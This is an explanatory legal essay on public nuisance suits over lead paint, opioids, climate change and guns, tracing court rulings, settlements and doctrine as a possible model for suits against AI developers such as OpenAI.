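# Public nuisance suits over lead paint, opioids, oil and social media as a model for suits against AI developers

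## What a public nuisance is, and how the lead-paint cases applied it to a product

Public nuisance is an old claim in English and American law against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole public shares, such as passage along a road or the use of a river. Governments bring most of the large suits. They ask a court to make the defendant stop the interference or pay to undo it, a remedy called abatement. Since the late 1990s, American states, counties, cities and school districts have brought the claim against makers of guns, lead paint and opioids, fossil fuel producers, and social media companies. In 2026 Florida and then California brought it against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

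The lead-paint suits are useful for learning how the claim works. Courts in several states heard nearly the same accusation against nearly the same companies, reached different conclusions, and explained their reasons at length.

### From blocked roads to a general definition

For most of its history public nuisance was a crime. *In re Lead Paint Litigation* (Hoens, 2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court's opinion on lead paint, lists what officials used to prosecute: obstructed highways and navigable streams, diseased animals, ponds that bred malarial mosquitoes, stored explosives, brothels, smoke and stench. The nuisance was usually on land the offender controlled, and officials could punish him or make him stop. Statutes later took over the criminal side, but the civil claim survived, and people looking for ways to sue polluters helped shape its modern wording.

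Section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the ..." The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practicing lawyers, published this summary of judge-made law in 1979. Under section 821B, a court may find an interference unreasonable if it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, or if a statute or regulation forbids the conduct. A court may also find it unreasonable if the conduct continues or has lasting effects, and the person responsible knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right. The Restatement is not binding by itself. States adopt it, narrow it or use their own definitions, and California's civil code has a broader one.

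A government suing for public nuisance has to prove a public right, an unreasonable interference with it, the defendant's responsibility for the nuisance, and causation.

A public right belongs to the community as a whole, and a large number of victims does not create one. In the Restatement's example, pollution of a stream deprives fifty or a hundred landowners along the bank of water for their own land. Each has a private complaint, but that alone does not make the pollution a public nuisance. It becomes one if it kills the fish in a navigable stream, because everybody then loses the right to fish there.

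In California, an interference must be substantial, meaning that it does significant harm, and unreasonable, meaning that the gravity of the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct.

States differ on when a defendant is responsible for a public nuisance. Some require the defendant to have had control over the harmful thing when it did the harm. Others, including California, require only that the defendant created the nuisance or helped create it. The owner of a pond that breeds mosquitoes would get the same result under either test, but the choice of test can decide a case against a manufacturer, because a manufacturer gives up control of its goods when it sells them.

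Causation has two links when the defendant is a company far from the harm. In *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association*, a trial judge borrowed a test for both from a Wisconsin appeal. Under that test, the company's conduct must be a substantial cause of the nuisance, and the nuisance must be a substantial factor in injuring the public.

Under Section 821C of the Restatement, public officials can sue to abate a public nuisance, but a private person can claim damages only for harm of a different kind from what everyone else suffered. For example, a driver can claim damages for crashing into an illegal roadblock but not for being delayed by it.

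Government lawyers like public nuisance suits because they avoid several requirements of an ordinary product liability suit, which needs an injured person, a defective product that caused the injury, and a filing date inside the time limit. In a nuisance suit the harm is the condition itself, so the government need not prove that any individual was injured. It can also sue over old conduct, because under California's code no lapse of time can make a public nuisance legal. California's judges also held that the defendants in the lead-paint case had no right to a jury, since the government wanted only abatement. But abatement looks forward, so a California government suing on the public's behalf cannot recover what it has already spent. Critics think the rules still favor governments far too much, and in the ABA Journal's *Primed for Lead Paint Litigation* the defense lawyer Phil Goldberg complained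 of a "super tort".

### California: liability for promotion

The one lead-paint suit that ended in a large payment began in Santa Clara County in 2000. Ten cities and counties were eventually part of it, including Los Angeles County and San Francisco, and it led to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company et al* (2017). The federal government had banned lead paint for homes in 1978, but old paint remained on the walls. It flakes, and on windows and doors it rubs into dust. Small children get the dust on their hands and swallow it, and the lead irreversibly damages their brains. After a 2013 trial without a jury, a judge held three companies liable: Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries (the maker of Dutch Boy paint) and ConAgra, a food company that had inherited the liabilities of the paint maker W. P. Fuller through a series of mergers.

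The companies had sold a lawful product, and the California courts accepted that selling it was not enough for liability. The Court of Appeal revived the nuisance claim in 2006 because the governments alleged that the companies had promoted lead paint for the insides of homes while knowing the hazard this would create. The court considered this far worse than making a defective product or failing to warn. In 2017 it confirmed that liability required actual knowledge of the hazard. The evidence had to support the inference that a company must have known, not merely that it should have known.

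That evidence was circumstantial but extensive. In 1900 an article in Sherwin-Williams's internal magazine described white lead, the main lead pigment, as "a deadly cumulative poison". In 1910 a lawyer for nearly all the country's paint manufacturers went to Congress to oppose a bill requiring a skull and crossbones on the label. In 1914 an official of the manufacturers' association told a convention of house painters that white-lead dust in a room was very dangerous to the people living there. In the 1930s the Lead Industries Association, the producers' trade group, sent its members reports that paint on toys, cradles and woodwork was poisoning children.

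The companies argued that nobody in those years could measure lead in blood, and that doctors worked out the role of household dust only in the 1970s. The California Court of Appeal considered this irrelevant, because a company could be liable without knowing the exact pathway or the smallest harmful dose if it knew that lead paint indoors put children at serious risk.

The evidence of promotion was more uneven. The governments relied on hundreds of advertisements, but the appeal judges discarded a large share of them because they were for exterior paint, promoted a brand in general, or came from hardware stores with no proven link to Fuller. Plenty of evidence remained against NL, including a 1929 picture book in which the Dutch Boy invites children to brighten up their playroom with lead paint. Fuller had a 1931 brochure with directions for interior use. The case against Sherwin-Williams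 was weaker. The judges cited newspaper advertisements from 1904 that recommended its paint for "inside" use, and its contributions to a trade campaign between 1937 and 1941. They still upheld the trial judge's finding because they were asking only whether the evidence could support it, though another trial judge might have found differently.

#### Causation without tracing the paint

Nobody could identify which company had made the paint in a particular home. That would normally defeat a product liability claim, but it did not matter here because the wrong was the promotion of lead paint. The governments had to show that the promotion had led people to put lead paint on interior surfaces, whoever had made the paint.

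Beginning in 1934, the Lead Industries Association ran a trade campaign that persuaded makers of lumber, windows and doors to recommend lead paint to their own customers. By 1939 it was telling its members that the campaign included about two million leaflets, and about twenty million labels for nearly all the window sashes and doors in the country. Windows and doors are the surfaces that grind paint into dust. California requires only that a defendant's conduct be a "substantial factor" in the harm, a low bar that any contribution meets if it is more than negligible or theoretical. The judges found it reasonable to infer that at least some people had followed the campaign's advice.

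Blaming the painters who applied the paint or the landlords who let it peel did not help the companies either. The trial judge could reasonably conclude that the only link between the promotion and the present hazard was the people who followed the advertising. Each company was liable for all of the harm because none had offered a workable way to divide it.

#### The home as a public resource

The companies also argued that a child poisoned in a private home suffers a private injury, since the public has no right to be there. The judges replied that housing is an essential community resource, like water, electricity or sewers, and that the community has a right to housing that does not poison children. This reasoning greatly broadens the idea of a public right. Food and medicine are essential too, so it is hard to name a widespread household danger that would affect no public right. California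 cases therefore depend mainly on the other requirements, especially knowing promotion.

#### The First Amendment

Liability for advertising raises a free-speech objection, which the court rejected. It reasoned that promoting lead paint for interiors implied that the paint was safe there. If a company knew it was not, its advertisements were misleading, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. If the company did not know, it was not liable anyway, because liability required knowledge. The court added that the order would not restrain anything the companies might want to say in future. The court's argument depends on the speech being advertising, which gets less constitutional protection than other speech.

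#### From $1.15 billion to $305 million

The trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund for inspections, public education and the repair of lead hazards in homes. The companies argued that this was really an award of damages. The appeal judges disagreed, because the money could pay only for future clean-up, not past costs, and any left after four years would return to the companies.

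The judges cut the fund sharply by limiting it to homes built before 1951. The original judgment covered homes built up to 1980, but the governments had no evidence that any of the three companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950. The judges would not assume that old advertisements still led people to buy the paint up to thirty years later. Most of the homes in the original order were too new to qualify under the new limit. In Los Angeles County, for example, about 900,000 of some 2.6 million older housing units were built before 1950.

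The California Supreme Court turned down the companies' appeal in February 2018 (Neltner, 2017, *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals*, later update). ConAgra (2018) petitioned the US Supreme Court, which also declined the case. Meanwhile the trial court had recalculated the fund at about $409 million. In July 2019 the three companies settled for $305 million, roughly a quarter of the original award, nineteen years after Santa Clara County first sued.

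### The states where the claim failed

Rhode Island's attorney general had sued earlier, in 1999, and at first had more success. In February 2006, after a four-month trial, a jury found that the lead pigment in buildings throughout the state, taken together, was a public nuisance, and it held Sherwin-Williams, NL and Millennium Holdings responsible, according to Silverstein's 2007 ruling on post-trial motions, *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc*. Simpson Thacher's *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2008) describes it as the first such verdict against makers of lead pigment. The clean-up would have cost an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Goodwin's *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State’s Public Nuisance Claim* (2008).

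The state's highest court threw all of it out, 4–0, in *State v. Lead Industries, Ass'n, Inc* (Williams, Suttell and colleagues, 2008). It held that the trial judge should have dismissed the claim at the start because the state could not allege two required elements, interference with a public right and control by the companies. The justices limited public rights to shared resources such as air, water and public rights of way, and refused to combine many private injuries in private homes into a public right. The companies also no longer controlled the pigment when it harmed children. However grave the problem, the justices wrote, nuisance law "simply does not provide a remedy for this harm" (quoted in JURIST, *Lead paint makers not liable for causing public nuisance*, 2008).

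New Jersey's Supreme Court had reached the same result a year earlier for different reasons. Twenty-six cities, towns and counties wanted manufacturers to pay for finding and removing lead paint, treating residents and running education programs. Justice Hoens was willing to assume a public right, because the legislature had declared hazardous lead paint in dwellings a public nuisance. But the same statute required the building's owner to clean it up. Hoens reasoned that intact paint is mostly harmless and that bad maintenance turns it into flakes and dust, so the owner, not the manufacturer, controls the nuisance.

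The New Jersey court decided its case on the issue of control, but the towns' claim had two other problems. The towns had asked for damages, which a public body suing in that capacity cannot recover. Their central complaint, that the companies had failed to warn of a known danger, also belonged under the state's product liability statute. Chief Justice Zazzali dissented, arguing that companies responsible for polluting the state's homes should not escape liability because older nuisance cases were different.

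Chicago and St. Louis lost on causation because courts in Illinois and Missouri required them to show which company's paint was at which address, and neither city could. The Illinois court also found that the companies lacked control.

Milwaukee got further, because a Wisconsin appeals court let its claim go to trial. In 2007 a jury found that there was a public nuisance but did not hold NL Industries liable for it. The city lost on the company's legal responsibility, not on whether a public right was involved.

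The California Court of Appeal explained the losses in Rhode Island, New Jersey, Illinois and Missouri by saying that those courts had ruled on the pleadings or on summary judgment and had never weighed evidence like that from the California trial. Rhode Island did hold a trial, but its Supreme Court considered only the state's allegations. This explanation is accurate but incomplete, because the states also applied different legal tests, which mattered more than the difference in evidence. Under the law of Rhode Island and New Jersey, a company loses control of its product once it sells it, so the brochures and the picture book probably would not have saved the cases there.

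### Lawyers who are paid only if they win

Few county law offices can afford twenty years of litigation against large manufacturers. According to the teaching collection Open Casebook, Rhode Island's attorney general, Sheldon Whitehouse, hired outside lawyers for a contingency fee, meaning they would get a share of whatever the state recovered and nothing if it lost. The California governments made similar arrangements. The paint companies objected, and the dispute reached the California Supreme Court in 2010, three years before the trial, as *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court*.

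The objection is that a lawyer paid a percentage of the recovery has a personal stake and may not be neutral. A lawyer who brings a public nuisance suit for the government acts somewhat as a prosecutor does, and is supposed to seek a just result rather than the largest one. If a company offers to clean up the hazard itself and pay no cash, the offer may serve the public well but leave the lawyer with nothing. California's high court had disqualified a private lawyer over this concern in 1985, after the city of Corona hired the lawyer to act against an adult bookstore at an hourly rate that doubled if the city won.

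In 2010 the court declined to extend that ban to every nuisance case. It held that governments may hire lawyers on contingency if their own lawyers control the case, can veto outside counsel's decisions, and include a supervisor who is personally involved. The contract must reserve settlement decisions to the public lawyers, and defendants must be free to contact them directly. Rhode Island's Supreme Court had set much the same conditions in 2008, in the opinion that ended the state's own suit. These terms are harder to enforce than to write into a contract, because a small public office may rely heavily on the outside firm's knowledge of the case.

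The court also explained why the paint companies needed less protection than the bookseller. They had stopped selling lead paint decades before. The suit did not threaten to close an operating business or restrain anyone's future speech, and at worst it would make the companies pay for a clean-up. A suit in which a government asks a court to change or shut down a product still on the market is closer to the bookstore case, and the government's contingency-fee contracts are more open to challenge.

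## The opioid cases: conflicting judgments and very large settlements

The lead-paint suits produced one large payment of $305 million. The opioid suits have produced settlements of about $50 billion, according to Newser's *Sackler Family Is Out of the Opioid Business for Good*. However, the first two state supreme courts to rule on the public nuisance claim in opioid cases rejected it.

Opioids are addictive painkillers such as oxycodone. American doctors began prescribing far more of them in the 1990s, and addiction and overdoses followed. Governments sued companies across the supply chain, accusing manufacturers of misleading doctors about the risks, distributors of shipping suspiciously large orders to pharmacies, and pharmacies of filling prescriptions they should have questioned.

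### Oklahoma's award and its reversal

Oklahoma sued three groups of manufacturers in 2017, and its case was the first to reach trial. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million, leaving Johnson & Johnson as the remaining defendant. The state dropped every claim except public nuisance and tried that claim before a judge, without a jury, over 33 days in 2019. It argued that the company had overstated the benefits of opioids and played down their dangers, partly by using marketing that named no product to tell doctors they were undertreating pain.

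The state asked for roughly $17 billion to pay for thirty years of treatment and prevention. Judge Thad Balkman held the company liable but thought the state had proved its costs for only one year, so he awarded $572 million. He then cut this to $465 million because of a calculation error, as Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021) explains. He had put one item, treatment standards for babies born dependent on opioids, at about $107 million instead of $107,000. Half of the corrected award was for treating addiction, and the rest was for some twenty other programs.

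Both sides appealed, with the state seeking twenty years of funding, or about $9.3 billion. In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled entirely against the state in *State of Oklahoma ex rel. Mike Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021).

The justices first limited the public right to shared resources, as Rhode Island's court had in the lead-paint case. Because people buy and use drugs individually, the justices considered the injuries private even when thousands of patients became addicted. The state argued that it was protecting public health, but the justices replied that their earlier public health cases concerned things like sewage and diseased animals, which have no beneficial use, whereas opioids treat pain.

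The justices also found that once Johnson & Johnson sold its drugs to wholesalers, it could not control how pharmacies dispensed them, doctors prescribed them or patients took them. The company had sold only 3% of the prescription opioids in the state, yet Balkman had charged it for the harm from all of them and given it no credit for what Purdue and Teva had paid. The justices also said the award was not abatement, because addiction would continue whether or not the company funded the state's programs.

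Finally, the justices objected that liability would have no limit. Negligence and product liability claims in Oklahoma expire after two years, but the nuisance claim covered drugs sold more than twenty years earlier. They also asked whether sugar producers and fast-food chains would next be held liable for obesity, or carmakers for air pollution. The vote was 5–1. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021), the dissenter, Justice James Edmondson, thought the majority had read the state's nuisance statute too narrowly.

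### Should nuisance law cover products at all?

The Oklahoma justices relied on an argument that legal scholars had been making for two decades. Donald Gifford's *Public Nuisance as a Mass Products Liability Tort* (2003) argued that products rarely violate a public right, and that nuisance law exists to end harmful conduct, which a manufacturer cannot do once it has sold the product. The American Law Institute came to a similar view in 2020. Its Restatement (Third) calls public nuisance "an inapt vehicle" for claims against the makers of dangerous products and leaves those claims to product liability law. Thomas Merrill's objection in *Is Public Nuisance a Tort?* (2011) is mainly that legislatures should decide what counts as a public nuisance. He sees it as a form of public enforcement, closer to criminal law than to an injury suit.

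Leslie Kendrick defends the newer suits in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), arguing that they can address widespread harm that regulators have failed to control. Kendrick also helped represent a group of legal scholars who filed a brief in the West Virginia opioid appeal.

The evidence in that appeal helps Kendrick's side. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which regulates controlled substances, did not have the staff to watch every distributor and pharmacy, so the system relied on companies to police themselves. Product liability law would have been a poor substitute, because a county that spends heavily on ambulances, foster care and addiction clinics is not an injured patient and so often has no claim under it. Merrill's concern is still serious, because the Oklahoma judge ended up writing a budget for 21 government programs, which is normally a legislature's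 job.

The Oklahoma court's warning about unlimited liability is only partly convincing. Balkman had held Johnson & Johnson liable for false and misleading marketing, and a company that sells sugar honestly has done nothing similar. Courts can also use the other parts of the claim to limit liability, as California's did in the lead-paint case, and opioid companies have won trials even under broad definitions of nuisance. The court objected more convincingly to making a company with a tiny share of the market pay for the whole epidemic. A judge could fix that by dividing the cost, but the claim itself doesn't guarantee that a judge will.

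### California: proving that the company's conduct did the harm

California's courts had already accepted that promoting a product can create a public nuisance, so its opioid trials were mostly about evidence. In the first trial, three counties (Santa Clara, Los Angeles and Orange) and the city of Oakland sued Johnson & Johnson, Teva, Endo and Allergan in Orange County. The plaintiffs estimated that abatement would cost up to $50 billion. Judge Peter Wilson ruled for the companies in November 2021, eight days before the Oklahoma reversal. He accepted that the crisis was real but found no proof that misleading marketing had led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. The rise in prescriptions did not prove this, because many were for patients who needed the drugs.

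This was harder to prove than causation in the lead-paint case, where every use of the paint inside a home added to the hazard. An opioid prescription can be medically appropriate, so Wilson wanted the governments to separate the harmful prescriptions from the useful ones. His decision does not bind other courts, and Johnson & Johnson, Teva and Allergan all later settled opioid claims nationally.

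San Francisco did better against Walgreens. A pharmacist sees each prescription, and federal rules require pharmacists to check the ones that look suspicious. In August 2022 federal judge Charles Breyer found that over fifteen years Walgreens had filled hundreds of thousands of prescriptions that showed warning signs without checking them properly, and that this had contributed substantially to the city's opioid epidemic. Walgreens settled in May 2023 for $230 million, so no appeals court reviewed the finding.

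### Ohio: a statute that abolished the claim

In November 2021 a federal jury in Cleveland found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had helped create a public nuisance in Lake and Trumbull counties in Ohio. The next year a judge ordered the pharmacy chains to pay $650.9 million for abatement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Federal appeals court axes $650M opioid judgment against CVS, Walmart and Walgreens*.

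The chains had argued from the start that Ohio had abolished this kind of claim. In 2002 the state's supreme court had allowed Cincinnati to sue gun manufacturers for public nuisance. The legislature responded with two amendments to the state's product liability statute. One abolished all judge-made product liability claims. Under the other, a product liability claim "also includes" a public nuisance claim over the marketing, distribution or sale of a product. The counties answered that the statute covered only suits for compensatory damages, and they were seeking abatement.

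The federal appeals court asked the Ohio Supreme Court to settle the point. Writing for a 5–2 majority in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, Deters (2024) held that the word "also" created a separate category of claim. The majority reasoned that the legislature had not limited this category to suits for damages, so the remedy the counties sought did not matter. Justice Stewart, dissenting in part, would have let suits for abatement continue and noted that other Ohio counties had spent their opioid money on treatment centers, drug courts and overdose medication.

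In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit vacated the $650 million judgment and dissolved the accompanying injunction (*In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, 2025). The Ohio Supreme Court had not considered whether the pharmacies behaved badly, so better evidence would not help another Ohio county. Legislatures in other states could pass the same statute.

Pennsylvania's highest court has agreed to decide whether Philadelphia's similar suit against CVS and other pharmacies can go ahead (O'Brien, 2026, *Pa. SC will decide fate of Philadelphia's 'public nuisance' opioid lawsuit*).

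### West Virginia: whether the distributors acted unreasonably

The longest-running lawsuit has been over Huntington, West Virginia, and the surrounding Cabell County. By 2017 more than a tenth of the area's nearly 150,000 residents were or had been addicted to opioids. Between 2001 and 2018 opioid overdoses killed 1,002 people in the county. The city and county sued the country's three largest drug distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, and asked for $2.5 billion to fund a fifteen-year abatement plan.

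Federal rules require distributors to look for suspicious orders and report them to the DEA. In 2007 the DEA made clear that distributors must not ship those orders either. Each distributor set a monthly limit for each pharmacy and reviewed orders above it. AmerisourceBergen's limit, for example, was three times a pharmacy's recent monthly average. The distributors often raised the limit when a pharmacy came close to it, and one AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies early enough that they could ask for an increase and keep their orders from being reported. Between 2007 and 2011 the company logged 775 orders above the limit at one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 of them to the DEA.

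Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses in 2021 and ruled for the distributors in 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of products. He also held that the distributors had acted reasonably, that overprescribing by doctors was an intervening cause of the harm, and that paying for treatment programs was not abatement.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, asked West Virginia's highest court whether the claim existed under state law. That court declined to answer in May 2025 because the parties still disputed the facts, so the federal judges had to predict its answer. Keenan (2025), in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation*, held that the effects of distributing too many opioids can be a public nuisance, because the state's courts had always defined the term broadly and never exempted products. The opinion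 also found that Faber had misread federal drug law by requiring distributors only to avoid pharmacies that were practically part of the illegal market, a standard found in neither the statute nor the regulations. The appeals court added that abatement can include money for programs, and sent the case back to Faber.

Defense lawyers criticized the ruling. In *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim*, Alexander (2025) invoked the principle that federal courts should not create new state-law claims without guidance from the state's highest court. Regulatory Oversight (2025) noted that the nuisance holding binds only federal courts in the Fourth Circuit applying West Virginia law.

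In November 2026 Faber ruled for the distributors again, in a 243-page decision. He found that pharmacies had placed bulk orders to fill prescriptions that doctors had mostly written in good faith, and that the distributors never saw the individual prescriptions, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*. He saw nothing unreasonable in filling such orders. Some trial evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Two Cabell County doctors together prescribed more than 24 million pills before losing their licenses, and an expert testified that the distributors had access to data that would have identified such doctors.

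The governments plan to appeal. Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, so the governments' best chance is probably to show that Faber has again applied the wrong legal standard. For now, federal courts read West Virginia law as allowing the claim, but the distributors have won both trial-court judgments.

### How a doubtful claim produced $26 billion

The largest settlement came before most of these decisions. In July 2021, the three distributors agreed to pay about $21 billion over eighteen years, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion over nine years, all without admitting wrongdoing.

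Much of the pressure to settle came from the way federal courts handle large numbers of similar suits. In 2017 a panel of judges gathered the opioid cases into a multidistrict litigation (MDL), which assigns related federal suits to one judge for the stages before trial. More than 3,000 governments eventually had cases before that judge, Dan Polster in Cleveland, or in state courts. Polster openly encouraged a settlement that would pay for treatment, and he scheduled bellwethers, test cases tried early so that both sides can judge what the remaining cases are worth. In October 2019, hours before the first trial was to begin, the distributors and Teva settled with two Ohio counties for about $260 million.

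Winning most of its trials would not protect a company in this position, because a few large defeats could cost more than settling with almost everyone. Huntington and Cabell County's proposed plan would have cost nearly $17,000 per resident. At that rate, the distributors' entire $21 billion settlement would cover only a little over a million people. The Oklahoma award was much smaller per person, but it covered only one year. At the same rate per person, an award for the whole country would have come to more than $35 billion a year.

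The law was also unsettled when the companies agreed to pay. Trial judges had let most of the nuisance claims go forward, and the first appellate decision on whether they were valid against manufacturers, according to FDLI's *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, was Oklahoma's, which came four months after the settlement. Johnson & Johnson had by then won in both Oklahoma and Orange County, and the agreement allowed the companies to withdraw if too few governments joined, but they went ahead in February 2022. The settlement gave them protection in the other forty-nine states that a victory in one state could not.

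The pharmacies' settlements show that timing can cost a defendant money. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed in November 2022 to pay nearly $14 billion nationally, three months after the judge's order in Ohio. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected the legal basis for that order two years later, but the national agreements remained in force.

Defendants say an MDL can force them to pay for weak claims. Pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription coverage for insurers, complained that Polster was making them "settle for enormous sums or litigate for years hundreds of cases", according to Law360's *PBMs Hammer Opioid Judge In Last-Ditch Gambit At 6th Circ*. The Sixth Circuit has since overturned his decision to admit hundreds of late cases against them and held that he "clearly abused" his authority, as Law360's *6th Circ. Blocks 100s Of Opioid MDL Cases Targeting PBMs* reports. The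 ruling protects defendants from some late additions, but it does not relieve the pressure to settle on a company that already faces thousands of suits.

The $26 billion agreement also requires governments to use at least 85% of the money to deal with the opioid epidemic, because many states had put their payments from the 1998 tobacco settlement into general budgets. A state received its full share only if its cities and counties joined or it passed a law barring their suits, which gave state officials a reason to get local governments to join. Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids. The distributors agreed to pool their data through an independent clearinghouse, so that a pharmacy could no longer hide large orders by splitting them among suppliers.

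### Purdue and the Sackler family

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, which halted the suits against it. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company and did not file for bankruptcy themselves. They offered its creditors up to $6 billion in exchange for releases that would end all civil opioid claims against the family, including claims by people who had not agreed to the deal.

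The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcies, challenged the arrangement. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) the US Supreme Court rejected it, 5–4. The majority held that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. The dissenters feared that victims would end up with less money, or none.

Purdue Pharma's replacement bankruptcy plan pays about $7.4 billion, of which the Sacklers contribute at least $6.5 billion over fifteen years. Creditors who refuse to release the family from legal claims receive a smaller payment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. More than 99% of the creditors who voted supported the plan, and it took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*.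 The Sacklers' first installment was $1.5 billion, and the next, of $500 million, is due in May 2027. Purdue's business has passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which will make medicines for overdoses and addiction.

Most of the money is for governments to spend on the epidemic, and about $850 million is for individuals. All fifty states will receive a share, according to NJBIZ's *NJ to get $125M from $7.4B nationwide opioid settlement*. They include North Dakota, where a judge dismissed the state's nuisance claim against Purdue in 2019 because the company no longer controlled its drugs after selling them.

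## Oil, guns and social media: how federal law blocks or narrows the claim

State law decided most of the lead-paint and opioid cases. Oil companies, gun makers and social media companies also have federal defenses that can end or narrow a nuisance claim before trial. Gun makers have the strongest protection because Congress passed a statute specifically for them. The US Supreme Court is considering how far federal law protects oil companies. Social media companies have had many of the accusations against them dismissed, but governments have won very large sums on those that remained.

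### Oil companies and the Clean Air Act

The early climate suits used federal nuisance law, which judges had developed for pollution that crosses state lines. In 2004 eight states and New York City sued five large power companies and asked a court to cap their carbon dioxide emissions. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim 8–0 in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Federal judges make law only where Congress has left a gap, and Congress had filled this one by letting the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. Lawyers call this displacement. The claim failed even though the EPA had not yet set limits for existing power plants, because Congress had left that decision to the agency.

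Kivalina, an Inupiat village of about 400 people in Alaska, asked for money instead. Storms were eroding its land because the sea ice that once protected it was forming later each year. The village sued ExxonMobil and about twenty other energy companies for the cost of moving, which government agencies had estimated at $95 million to $400 million. The Clean Air Act lets an agency limit future emissions but does not compensate anyone for past damage, so Kivalina argued that the act had not displaced its claim. In *Kivalina v. ExxonMobil* (2012), a federal appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that displacement removes the right to sue and not just one remedy. Because the agency's power to limit emissions had displaced federal nuisance law on greenhouse gases, the village could not use that law to get damages either.

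Both decisions were about federal judge-made law. The Supreme Court had left open whether governments could still sue under state law. Federal law overrides state law only through preemption, which is harder for a defendant to establish because it must show that Congress meant to override the states. Nearly 60 state and local governments have therefore sued oil companies in state courts since 2017, mostly accusing them of deceiving the public about climate change. None of these suits had reached trial after nine years, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026).

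The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for public nuisance, trespass and consumer deception, among other claims. They want the companies to help pay for coping with heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods. Colorado's Supreme Court voted 5–2 in 2025 to let the case go ahead, according to the UCLA law blog Legal Planet. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) to consider whether federal law precludes state-law claims for injuries caused by the effect of interstate and international emissions on the climate. It also told the parties to argue whether it has jurisdiction yet, since it can normally review only a state court's final judgment. Kusnetz (2026) writes in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could determine whether more than two dozen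 similar claims proceed.

The companies argue that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act both prevent one state from applying its law to emissions from everywhere else. They can cite a 1987 decision that barred Vermont landowners from using Vermont nuisance law against a paper mill in New York, though it let them use New York's. Boulder's supporters reply that the Clean Air Act expressly preserves state remedies. The law professor Alejandro Camacho, writing in Legal Planet, adds that the Supreme Court once upheld a state damages award against a nuclear company even though federal regulators alone regulated nuclear safety. He is also right that the Clean Air Act regulates emissions and not advertising, but he goes too far in claiming that no federal statute has ever preempted a state deception claim. In 1995 the Court held that federal airline law preempted consumer-fraud claims over frequent-flyer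 miles.

At the argument on October 5, 2026, Boulder's lawyer told the justices that the case was about deception, not emissions. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Justice Kavanaugh doubted this and described a "wall of precedents" against state claims over interstate pollution. I think Boulder's main weakness is that even if the wrong was deception, it harmed Boulder only by increasing emissions worldwide.

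The companies' constitutional argument also had a poor reception. Justice Kagan asked what text and precedent supported it, and Chief Justice Roberts noted that people often sue in their own state over harm that began in another. Several justices, including Thomas and Jackson, asked whether the Court should be hearing the case so early. Exxon's lawyer conceded that the companies' only injury so far was their legal fees. If the justices find that they lack jurisdiction, Boulder's suit continues in Colorado. Justice Alito has recused himself, so the Court could split 4–4, which would also leave the Colorado ruling in place. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027.

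The federal government supports the companies, but its own policy has made it harder for them to argue that the Clean Air Act leaves no room for state law. In February 2026, a few months after the government told the Court that the act preempts Boulder's claims, the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*. The 2011 decision rested on the EPA's power to regulate those gases, which the agency now disclaims.

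### The gun makers' statute

Beginning in 1998, more than thirty cities and counties sued gun makers. Many accused them of creating a public nuisance by supplying dealers whose guns were repeatedly used in crimes. Most of the suits failed, but a few, including Cincinnati's, survived long enough to worry the industry. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm that other people cause by using guns illegally. It also required courts to dismiss such suits already under way.

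The act has an exception for a company that knowingly violates a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation is a proximate cause of the harm. New York City tried to use the state's general criminal nuisance statute to meet this exception and lost in 2008. In 2021 New York's legislature passed a nuisance statute specifically about guns, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2025. Several other states have passed similar laws, so state legislatures still have some power to allow these suits despite the act's strong protections.

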